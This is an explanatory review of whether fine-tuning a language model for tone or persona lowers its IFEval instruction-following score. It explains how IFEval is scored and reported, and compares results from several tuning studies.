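# Does tuning a language model's style or persona cost it instruction-following, and how should IFEval scores be read?

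## What is style or persona fine-tuning, and why might it cost instruction-following?

Style fine-tuning is further training of a language model to change how it speaks, such as its tone, warmth or formality. Persona fine-tuning aims to give it a consistent character, such as a sarcastic or gentle assistant. Developers do both because many users find a chat model's default voice stiff. Some find that the retuned model scores lower on IFEval, a test of instructions that a short program can check, such as "use no commas". It is often unclear whether the new voice caused the lower score. The direct evidence is thin, and most of it comes from small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and retrain), often with around 8 billion parameters.

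A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example conversations and on people's judgements of answers, which makes it a chat model that replies to the user and mostly follows instructions. Its default style and its tendency to follow instructions both come largely from this later training and depend on the same weights, so retraining the model to change its style might also make it worse at following instructions.

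### Training a new voice

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with a finished answer, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce that answer word by word. To teach a tone, the answers only have to be written in that tone. For example, a user asks for help with meditation, and the answer begins "I totally get it! Quieting the mind can be super tough".

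That line comes from a dataset that Çalık and Akkus built for a different method, direct preference optimization (DPO), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In a pair explaining quantum entanglement, the chosen answer begins "Quantum entanglement, man it's like, this crazy cool phenomenon in physics", and the rejected one gives a textbook definition.

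The arithmetic of DPO is worth a look, because it shows what the training does and does not reward. Call an answer's "gain" the logarithm of its probability under the model now, divided by its probability under the model at the start. For each pair, training tries to lower this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of the chosen answer − gain of the rejected answer])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, often set to 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At the start, both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. It falls by the same amount if the chosen answer's probability stays the same and the rejected one's drops to a quarter of its old value. Because DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two gains, a model can learn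 the casual voice largely by becoming less likely to write formally.

The preferred and rejected answers in a tone dataset rarely differ in tone alone. Çalık and Akkus used Llama 3 405B to write questions and the smaller Llama 3 70B to answer each one twice, under different standing instructions. For the casual answers, the model was told to use everyday words, jokes, personal stories and questions back to the user, and was allowed to use emojis. For the formal answers, it was told to be clear and precise, use sound sentence structure and avoid needless elaboration. In all 10,884 samples, the rejected answer is the one the model wrote when told to be precise, so training against these answers may teach more than friendliness.

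Both methods can change every weight in the model, but many style-tuning projects use a less resource-intensive technique called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at "rank 8" trains two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8, about 65,000 numbers in all. Their product is scaled and added to the original matrix. The training items, including the entanglement pair, stay the same, but training changes only the added numbers.

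Çalık and Akkus chose rank 8 to preserve their models' existing knowledge. A low rank restricts the directions in which a matrix can change, but it puts no hard limit on how far the matrix changes. IFEval scores still fell by three to nine points in all three models they tuned, so the low rank did not fully protect instruction-following.

Training a whole persona is more involved. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models on eleven characters each, including humorous, poetic, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. For each character they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as one saying that the speaker enjoys gentle teasing. A larger teacher model answered prompts with the constitution provided, and its answers became the chosen side of DPO pairs. The student model's own answers, written without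 the constitution, became the rejected side. The training also included a penalty for drifting from the starting model's predictions and a term that directly rewards the chosen answer, so that the model doesn't learn only by making rejected answers less likely.

The half-trained student then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself as training data for a round of SFT. The procedure changes how the model responds. For example, when asked where to buy steroids, the stock Llama 3.1 8B model gives a one-line refusal. The trained versions also refuse, but the sarcastic one mocks the user's bodybuilding ambitions and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone.

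### Personas without retraining

The simplest way to give a model a persona without changing its weights is to put a description such as "You are a pirate" ahead of the user's question, usually in a system prompt, a block of text that the user does not see. The model behaves differently because it has different text to continue. The persona lasts as long as that text stays in place, and the model has to divide its attention between that text and the user's instructions.

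Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, describe a typical method. For each of 50 behaviours, they wrote a first set of five prompts that bring the behaviour out and a second set of five that bring out its opposite or a neutral manner, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They ran all 200 combinations through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the activations at layer 15, and subtracted the average for the second set from the average for the first. The difference is the steering vector. Adding it at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, pushes the model's answers towards the behaviour.

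Trained characters seem to hold better than those set by a system prompt or by steering. Maiya and colleagues found that theirs more often withstood prompts designed to break the role. But the weaker methods provide clearer evidence about instruction-following, because they leave the weights unchanged and a developer can switch them off. If they lower a score, damage from training cannot be the reason.

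### How to measure a gain in style

Judging whether a change in style weakens instruction-following requires knowing how much the style changed, and the most direct way to find out is to ask people. Çalık and Akkus showed volunteers two anonymous answers, one from a stock model and one from its tuned version, and asked which was more human-like. They removed emojis so that these would not reveal which model wrote each answer. Over 2,000 votes in total, people picked the tuned Llama and Qwen models about 90% of the time and the tuned Mistral model about 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

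The margins are large, and the change in voice is surely real. But most voters were high-school students, most of them not native English speakers, and the 500 test questions came from the same procedure as the training questions. The votes therefore show how the models sound in the kind of chat they were tuned for, but are weak evidence of how they sound when a user asks for a table or a legal summary.

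Readability formulas are easy to compute and give the same result every time. The best known, Flesch reading ease, gives higher scores to easier text. It starts from 206.835, subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence, and subtracts 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. Çalık and Akkus' instructions to the answering model include a sample of professional tone, "I can assist you with finding information on that topic", which scores about 61. The conversational counterpart, "Sure thing! Let me help you find out more about that", scores about 109. The formula detects this shift, but it doesn't measure warmth, since "Go away. I do not care." scores about 105. It can confirm that a model now writes more simply, but that is only part of what most style tuning is meant to achieve.

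Most recent work uses another language model as the judge. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the target trait, with a separate rubric for each trait, and again on coherence and on relevance to the question. Separate scores are useful because a gain in charm can mask a loss in relevance when the judge gives only one overall score.

Maiya and colleagues used a less direct method. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without revealing its choice, and a judge model decided from the answer which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such contests they computed Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players from wins and losses. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from a moderate 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the same characters, which suggests that the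 constitutions influenced the final rankings more than the starting models did. One weakness is that the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher that wrote the chosen answers, so the judgments and the training data may both reflect one model's interpretation of a trait such as "loving".

Style has to be measured in a model's answers rather than with a personality questionnaire. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire of 300 items written specifically for language models. The models' descriptions of themselves were stable, but they did not predict how the models behaved.

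Interest in models' style and persona has spread beyond research on fine-tuning. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) offers a software toolkit for measuring personality traits in models and in the human preference data that developers train on. It was motivated partly by an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose wordy, emoji-heavy style raised concerns on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models.

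A newer example is AA-PersonalityBench, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. *AI Model Evaluations*, the company's catalogue of tests, describes it as measuring how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. It scores 30 judged traits, combined into 8 indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of communication. The dataset is private, which makes it harder for developers to train towards the test but also harder for outsiders to check it. The catalogue lists the benchmark under writing and personality, separately from tests of instruction-following. Buyers can look up both scores for a finished model, but they can't tell from those scores whether improving one lowered the other.

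### What would count as a trade-off

A trade-off between style and instruction-following means that strengthening the style reduces instruction-following when everything else stays the same. Showing a trade-off therefore requires evidence that instruction-following falls as the style gets stronger, and that nothing else caused the fall.

Testing whether instruction-following gets worse as a style gets stronger requires measuring it at several levels of the style. Bas and Novak ran a similar test with steering, although they measured relevance and coherence rather than obedience to instructions. They raised the steering strength in steps from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the trait grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The developer therefore trades relevance for more of the trait only below the peak, since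 steering harder beyond it reduces both. So one should compare instruction-following with the style actually achieved, because steering strength and the number of training steps are poor measures of it.

The effect of style is hard to isolate because a tuned model differs from its parent in more than voice. It has also had another round of training on a particular set of questions, with answers from another model and perhaps of a different typical length. Çalık and Akkus compared each stock model with one tuned version. They did not report a version trained on the same questions with neutral answers, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the casual tone. Maiya and colleagues report no loss on common benchmarks after character training, but this does not rule out a loss in instruction-following, because a model can keep its general knowledge and still get worse at keeping to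 a word limit.

A single lower score after one training run could therefore have four explanations, and more than one may apply. The drop may be noise, since two models that follow instructions equally well can score differently on a limited set of prompts. The new style may cause the checking program to fail answers that a human reader would say followed the instructions. The training may have done damage that any fine-tuning would do, whatever the tone of the examples. Or learning the style may have made the model worse at following instructions, which is the only one of the four that is a trade-off in the sense defined here.

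## What does IFEval test, and how does it score an answer?

IFEval, short for Instruction-Following Evaluation, is a set of 541 English prompts with small programs that check a model's answers. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a cheap and repeatable alternative to human graders, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree, and to language models used as graders, which make mistakes. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which extended IFEval to prompts with up to ten instructions, shows how large those mistakes can be. On prompts with five instructions, the checking programs passed 57.4% of answers as meeting every instruction, while GPT-4o passed 81.5%.

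IFEval uses only verifiable instructions, which a simple program can check by, for example, counting words or searching for a comma. None of the checks concerns wit, because such a program can't tell whether a paragraph is witty.

### The instructions and the prompts

Zhou and colleagues defined 25 types of instruction in nine groups. Most types have a blank to fill, such as a number of words or a keyword, so one type can appear in many prompts.

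| Group | Types | Examples of what a prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include or avoid certain words; use a word or letter a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Answer entirely in a named language |
| Length | 4 | Write a set number of words, sentences or paragraphs |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript; leave placeholders in square brackets |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use an exact number of bullet points; add a marked title; answer in JSON, a format for structured data |
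| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering; give two separate answers |
| Letter case | 3 | Write only in capitals, or only in lowercase |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase; put the whole answer in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose types of instruction that they thought were either easy to check or common in real applications. Far more users need a word limit or JSON than an answer that contains a certain letter dozens of times. In *M-IFEval*, a version of the test in French, Japanese and Spanish, Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) concede that some checkable instructions may seem unnatural, but defend them as a way to find out what models struggle with. A developer whose model scores lower after tuning should therefore check which types of instruction it now fails, because control of letter counts matters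 less to most users than control of length.

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by first attaching one to three random instructions to each task, such as "write an essay". Random instructions can clash, for example when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. To reduce this problem, they gave a language model a few worked examples and used it to find illogical prompts, which they removed. A tested model might also do well only because it copes with one fixed wording, so they used a language model in the same way to rephrase the remaining prompts. Finally, they checked and edited each prompt by hand.

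Some prompts were still faulty after the editing. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic validity check on the original prompts. Many of those it flagged were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them before testing any models. Scores on the uncorrected set probably include a few failures caused by faulty prompts.

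Dussolle and colleagues count 834 instructions in the 541 prompts, with one instruction in 305 prompts, two in 179 and three in 57. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a documentation page for a test library from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example with three. The prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. One check counts the words, another looks for commas and a third counts the highlighted sections, but none compares the summary with the article.

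### Strict and loose scoring

Under the strict rule, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail an answer that most readers would accept. Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. Markdown marks bold text with asterisks, so the email ends with asterisks instead of the exact sentence and fails the check.

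The loose rule allows for such cases with three edits:

1. Remove markdown's marks for emphasis, chiefly single and double asterisks.
2. Remove the first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:".
3. Remove the last line, which may be a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

The program checks eight versions of the answer, one for each combination of the three edits, including no edits. The instruction counts as followed if any version passes. The loose score can never be lower than the strict score, because the unedited answer is one of the eight.

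The extra tolerance also creates false passes. If the limit is 100 words and the user receives an answer of 108, removing a ten-word first line for scoring leaves 98, and the answer passes.

A less obvious kind of false pass occurs because the program applies the rule to each instruction separately. In the Raymond III example, suppose the summary has 304 words and opens with "Sure, here is the summary:", which contains its only comma. The full answer is long enough but has a comma, and removing the first line removes the comma but leaves only 299 words. The answer gets credit for both instructions, although no single version satisfies both.

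Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one because it can pass answers that don't follow the instructions. The loose score is useful for style tuning because it allows for a chatty opening or sign-off, though not for chattiness in the middle of an answer.

### Counting prompts or counting instructions

IFEval has four scores, because strict and loose scoring each give a prompt-level and an instruction-level accuracy. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of the 541 prompts whose answer meets every instruction. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of the 834 instructions that the answers meet. If the summary of Raymond III is long enough and has its highlighted sections but contains a comma, it scores zero at prompt level and two out of three at instruction level.

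Prompt-level scores magnify small changes in how often a model follows each instruction. Suppose a prompt has three instructions, and a model meets each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It meets all three with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. If fine-tuning lowers the probability for each instruction by three points, to 87%, the probability of meeting all three falls by seven points, to 65.9%.

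The effect on the whole test is smaller, because more than half of the prompts contain a single instruction. If a model meets every instruction with the same probability p, its expected prompt-level accuracy is:

(305p + 179p² + 57p³) / 541

If p falls from 90% to 87%, the predicted prompt-level score falls from 85.2% to 81.0%. The formula is crude, since some instructions are much harder than others and failures can occur together, but it fits the first published results well. GPT-4 met 83.57% of instructions under the strict rule, so the formula predicts a prompt-level score of 76.4%. The actual score was 76.89%. For Google's PaLM 2 S, the formula predicts 43.5%, and the actual score was 43.07%.

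The prompt-level score depends on how failures cluster as well as how many there are. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compared a new training method with ordinary next-word training on the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The new method scored 2.22 points higher at prompt level and 0.96 points higher at instruction level, or 12 more prompts but only eight more instructions. Its remaining failures must have been concentrated in fewer prompts. A prompt-level change can therefore overstate how much a model's handling of single instructions has changed.

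### Which score a published figure reports

Developers often publish a single "IFEval" number, but they do not all use the same score. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, offers all four scores and treats prompt-level strict accuracy as the primary one. The headline figure in Inspect Evals is the average of all four.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, used another figure. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user could not find the source of the leaderboard's IFEval score of 25.19 for Llama 2 7B. The results file listed strict accuracy of 18.48% at the prompt level and 31.89% at the instruction level. Another user suggested that the leaderboard averaged the two, which gives 25.19 after rounding.

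Research papers also differ in how they report the four scores. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives each one separately. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four and calls this the standard protocol. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses only instruction-level loose accuracy, usually the highest of the four. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) averages the strict and loose scores at each level. It also describes loose scoring as ignoring details such as letter case or extra spaces, which are not among Zhou and colleagues' three edits.

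The 2023 results show how much the choice matters. Every figure in a column below comes from the same set of answers.

| Figure reported | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.9 | 43.1 |
| Average of the two strict scores | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| Average of all four scores | 81.3 | 51.2 |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.4 | 59.1 |

GPT-4's score is more than eight points higher in the bottom row than in the top row. The gap between the models shrinks from 34 points in the top row to 26 in the bottom. The gap between a tuned model and its parent also depends on the row, so a five-point drop in one study may not equal a five-point drop in another.

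Test settings also differ between papers. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* limits answers to 1,280 tokens (words or pieces of words), while *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* allows 2,048. An answer that hits the limit is cut off before any closing phrase the prompt required. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a comma in the reasoning could make the answer fail a ban on commas. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) removes the reasoning and checks only the final answer.

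Turning on a model's reasoning can also raise or lower its score. In tests for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.2 with reasoning and 87.2 without, while Qwen3-32B scored 86.0 with reasoning and 88.3 without. A developer comparing a tuned model with its parent should run both under the same settings rather than take the parent's score from a published table.

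### What the score leaves out

IFEval checks whether an answer follows verifiable instructions, not whether it is correct or useful. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, location and year, and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. Only the word limit is verifiable, so an answer within it would pass even if it gave the wrong person, city and year or was about something else entirely. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model less accurate or less helpful without lowering its IFEval score.

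IFEval also doesn't test tone, which Zhou and colleagues left out on purpose. They give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard for success. Some prompts do mention humour, such as one that asks for a funny and memorable name for a new time zone, but no check tests whether the name is funny.

This makes IFEval a one-sided test of style tuning. Its score doesn't reflect gains in human-likeness, such as the one Çalık and Akkus measured. It also doesn't measure one loss that style tuning seems especially likely to cause. If a model trained to be casual can no longer write formally when asked, it has become worse at following instructions, but its IFEval score might stay the same.

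A program can check a few instructions about tone in languages other than English. For example, Dussolle and colleagues' French prompts include an instruction to address the reader informally, which is checkable because French, unlike English, has separate words for the formal and informal "you".

The test also consists of single requests, so it can't show whether a model still obeys a word limit ten messages after the user set it. It has few if any conflicting instructions, because Zhou and colleagues tried to remove them. A persona often creates such conflicts, for example when a system prompt calls for a talkative character and the user wants one sentence.

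Each prompt also tests only one wording and one set of numbers. Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. For Qwen3-8B, a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. Passing an IFEval prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass a nearly identical one.

### How much room is left at the top

When IFEval came out, GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the prompts under strict scoring. Leading models now fail far fewer. The 2026 model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists IFEval scores for six strong models, ranging from 90.9 for Claude 4.5 Opus to 94.8 for GPT-5.2. On IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, the same six range from 58.0 to 76.5. Qwen3.5 comes fifth on IFEval and first on IFBench, so a model's rank near the top of IFEval is a poor guide to how well it handles harder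 instructions.

Larger models no longer reliably score higher on IFEval. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scores 92.6, while Qwen's model card for a smaller version lists 93.4 for a model with 122 billion parameters and 95.0 for one with 27 billion. On IFBench, all three score between 76.1 and 76.5. The simplest reading is that they follow instructions about equally well, and their IFEval scores differ because of chance or details of training.

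By November 2026 the highest scores were close to 97. LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a page that tracks 151 models, lists 96.7 for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 92.4 for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better assistant overall. Its higher score more likely reflects training that suits this kind of instruction.

Scores at this level are also hard to compare on the tracker. Its 96.5 for Sarvam-105B is prompt-level strict accuracy averaged over four samples, but its entry for LFM3 does not record which score it uses. Liquid AI's card on Ollama for an earlier model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, reports the average of all four IFEval scores, which is usually higher than prompt-level strict accuracy. If Liquid AI did the same for LFM3, that model may rank below Sarvam-105B on prompt-level strict accuracy.

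Scores are now so close to the maximum that a few prompts can change how models rank. A model with a prompt-level score of 95% fails 27 prompts, some of which may be faulty. A two-point lead amounts to about 11 prompts and may well be noise. A model with a high score can also fail on slightly different versions of the same prompts. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5 on their corrected prompts, but 78.4% when it had to pass ten related versions of each prompt.

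The models in most style-tuning studies start further below the maximum score. Shanghai AI Lab measured 73.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, which leaves room for a score to rise or fall. How to read a drop depends on the starting score. A three-point drop at prompt level means about 16 more failed prompts, which is 11% more failures for a model that starts at 73% but 60% more for one that starts at 95%.

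## How far do scores fall when a model is tuned for tone?

Published changes in IFEval scores range from a drop of nine points to a gain of nearly two. Çalık and Akkus trained three open-weight models to sound more human, and all three scored lower afterwards. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made one of the same models far more empathetic, and its score stayed within two points of the original. Most other studies of tone and persona tested knowledge, mathematics or safety instead.

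### Three models trained to sound human

Çalık and Akkus trained each model for one pass over their 10,884 pairs, using DPO with LoRA. They then ran the original and tuned versions on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows how many points each score gained or lost.

| Test | Content | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Verifiable instructions | −9.11 | −3.01 | −9.29 |
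| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | −0.23 | −0.41 | +3.02 |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | −0.23 | 0.00 | +1.73 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | −0.45 | +1.01 | −0.34 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | +0.40 | −0.03 | +0.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | +0.41 | +1.24 | +0.03 |

IFEval scores fell from 74.08 to 64.97 for Llama, from 75.85 to 72.84 for Qwen and from 63.80 to 54.51 for Mistral. The leaderboard's figure appears to be the average of strict prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, so the drop in points does not directly give the number of additional failed prompts. If a model meets every instruction with the same probability, the drops amount to about 55 more failed prompts out of 541 for Llama, 53 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. Chance is a much more plausible explanation for Qwen's drop than for the other two.

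Çalık and Akkus note that most of the change comes from IFEval, but conclude that the models lost no noticeable accuracy. Their six-test averages make that conclusion look better supported than it is, because averaging divides a change in any one test by six. Mistral's loss on IFEval takes only 1.55 points off its average, and its results on the other tests, mainly BBH, add back 0.89, so the average falls by less than a point.

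Çalık and Akkus also give an average change of −1.20 for Llama, but the six changes in their table average −1.54. The error seems to be in the stock model's average, which they print as 23.57 although its six scores average 23.91. IFEval accounts for nearly all of the drop, since the other five changes average −0.02.

The steady scores on those five tests are weaker evidence than they look. Some scores had almost no room to fall. Qwen scored 0.00 on the mathematics test both before and after training, and stock Llama scored only 1.23 on GPQA and 1.60 on MuSR. BBH and MMLU-Pro are more informative, because the stock models scored between 28 and 37 on them and no tuned model lost as much as half a point. But these tests are mostly multiple-choice, so a model can change how it speaks without changing its score. IFEval checks the text that a model writes, so a new voice can affect the result.

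The models that gained most in human-likeness did not lose most on IFEval. The tuned Mistral had the largest drop, though voters preferred it by the narrowest margin. Llama and Qwen did equally well with voters, but Llama lost three times as many points as Qwen. The size of the loss therefore depends on more than how human the model sounds, although three models are too few to rule out a trade-off between human-likeness and instruction-following.

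### Two untested causes

One possible cause is that the rejected answers were meant to be structured and precise as well as formal. Keeping to a word limit or ending on an exact phrase requires similar precision, so DPO may have made the models less precise as well as less formal.

This explanation has limits. The "structure" meant grammar and well-built sentences, not headings or bullet points, and the tuned models could still format their answers. Asked about the meaning of life, the tuned Llama produced a list of five points, followed by questions to the user and an emoji. A fair test would use casual answers that are as concise and orderly as the formal ones. If IFEval scores still fell, the lack of order in the chosen answers could not be the reason.

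The other possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Çalık and Akkus used 0.0002, which may be high for DPO. Maiya and colleagues appear to have used a quarter of that, 0.00005, for their DPO stage. A rate that is too high can change a model more than the new style requires, which may lower its IFEval score.

The two studies differ less than their learning rates suggest, because LoRA also multiplies its added matrices by a setting called alpha divided by the rank. That factor was 0.5 (4/8) for Çalık and Akkus and 2 (128/64) for Maiya and colleagues. Multiplying each learning rate by its factor gives 0.0001 in both cases, so by this crude measure, a step of training changed the models about equally. However, Maiya and colleagues also penalized drift from the original model, which Çalık and Akkus do not mention doing. To settle how much the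 learning rate matters, someone would have to train the same model on the same pairs at several learning rates.

### Empathy training with no clear loss

Wang and colleagues at Tencent started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the human-like study. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. The model held conversations with a simulated user, a language model given a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updated a mood score from 0 to 100, and the reward was the final score divided by 100.

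The researchers wrote 500 scenarios about problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. They trained the model twice with each of two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, once requiring it to write out its thoughts before replying and once without this requirement. The empathy score below comes from similar simulated conversations.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Empathy score | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
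| Stock model | 13.3 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 72.3 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, with thinking | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| PPO, with thinking | 79.2 | 68.6 |

The four trained versions average 70.7 on IFEval, almost exactly the stock model's score, though their empathy scores are at least about five times the stock model's. This is the best published evidence that a model's tone can change a lot without much loss in instruction-following.

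The table also hints at a trade-off, since IFEval scores fall as empathy rises among the four trained versions. But the two lowest IFEval scores belong to the versions that think before replying, and the thinking may be the cause, for example if the scoring program checked the thoughts along with the answer. The spread is also only 3.7 points, or about 20 prompts if these are prompt-level scores.

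It is unclear how much the IFEval answers reflected the new tone. The model was trained with a standing prompt saying that it was chatting with a friend and should keep the conversation warm, natural and casual. If IFEval was run without this prompt, the model may have answered in close to its old tone. A developer whose product always uses such a prompt would need to test the model with it.

The two projects also differed in where the training text came from. Reinforcement learning of this kind uses on-policy data, which are answers the model being trained has just written. In the human-like study, every answer came from Llama 3 70B, which is larger than any of the three models trained on its answers. Perhaps the IFEval scores fell because the models were imitating another model, regardless of its tone.

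### Another model's answers, and a pirate's

Experiments from 2026 count against that idea. Researchers used SFT with LoRA to train several models, including Qwen models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, to reproduce other models' answers to Alpaca, a public set of general chat requests. These teacher models ranged in strength from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave each trained model 200 questions from each of four tests: IFEval, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, the mathematics test MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

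IFEval and MMLU scores mostly held, while some models became much worse at mathematics. The damage varied with the pairing of student and teacher. A stronger teacher did not prevent it, and removing mathematical questions from the training data made no difference. According to the researchers, a long solution depends on habits such as how a model lays out and checks its steps. After training on Llama's answers, for instance, the Qwen models stopped using their usual mathematical notation and formatting, so they were reasoning in a way their earlier training had not prepared them for.

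Several further tests fit this explanation. Qwen models trained on Llama's answers completed solutions better when the researchers supplied an opening in the model's original style. Training on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher did much less harm than training on its prose. The strongest evidence is that a little further training on chat answers the model had written before the experiment usually restored most of the lost performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests. Since performance recovered so easily, the models probably had not lost their mathematical ability.

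A model can take on another assistant's voice and keep most of its IFEval score. The test used only 200 prompts, so a three-point loss like Qwen's in the human-like study would be six prompts and easy to miss. A nine-point loss would be 18 prompts and should usually be visible. Training on another model's text is therefore unlikely to explain the larger drops by itself, though DPO may do harm that SFT on the same text would not.

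In another experiment, the same researchers separated the effect of a style from the effect of learning from another model. They had each model answer the chat requests twice, once normally and once under a system prompt telling it to talk like a pirate. They then trained one copy of each model on its normal answers and another on its pirate answers, both with an ordinary system prompt. Because each model wrote its own pirate answers, training on them could not teach it another model's reasoning patterns.

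Pirate training did little or no harm on the other tests but lowered IFEval scores. The researchers attribute the drop to IFEval directly penalising features of pirate speech. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both copies learned from the same author's answers to the same requests, written in different styles. Çalık and Akkus had no such control. The pirate result shows that a strong enough style can lower IFEval scores by itself, but most developers want a much milder change than a pirate voice.

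### Obedience to a request for tone

Tuning can also make a model better at following an instruction that IFEval doesn't test. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted answers that would sound natural when a voice assistant read them aloud. They had a language model write questions about Wikipedia passages and answer them in a conversational tone. They kept only answers with a Flesch reading ease of at least 75, and held back 1,000 of the resulting 10,000 pairs for testing.

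An answer counted as conversational if its Flesch reading ease score reached 60. The stock models received a prompt that asked for a natural, conversational tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60. The tuned models received a shorter prompt that asked only for the tone.

| Model | Conversational answers, stock | Conversational answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 97.4% |
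| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 97.6% |

A developer who relied on the prompt alone would have missed the reading-ease target more than half the time with every model. A program can verify this target, but it is not among IFEval's 25 instruction types.

The stock models still followed some of the prompt. Asked about a tool for software teams, GPT-4.1 mini gave three short, plain sentences that kept to the length limit and would sound reasonable aloud, but words such as "automates" and "reliably" lowered the score to 43. Marquardt and Brule had also used the same formula to choose their training answers, so the tuned models had learned from text that already passed the test. Their employer, Restack, sponsored the work and sells software for deploying models.

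A larger doubt is whether "obedience" is the right word. A model that has learned to use casual language all the time will satisfy a request for casual language even if the request has no effect on its output. Distinguishing obedience from habit would require asking the tuned model for a formal paragraph. Marquardt and Brule instead checked that tuning had not made the content of the answers worse, by measuring how similar they were in meaning to reference answers. That similarity rose slightly after tuning.

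The learning rate also affects how much of the new style a model picks up. In one of their set-ups, with Llama 3.2 1B and only 100 training examples, the share of conversational answers rose from 32% at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 78% at 0.0002 and 95% at 0.001. A developer who lowers the rate to protect IFEval may simply get less of the new style. Two training settings are comparable only if they change the style by about the same amount.

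### Character and warmth studies that tested other abilities

Maiya and colleagues claim that character training causes little or no loss, based on five tests of three of their eleven characters. The tests were TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and MMLU, and did not include IFEval. Each test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to ready-made answers. The model doesn't write an answer, so a sarcastic aside or a poetic opening can't lower its score.

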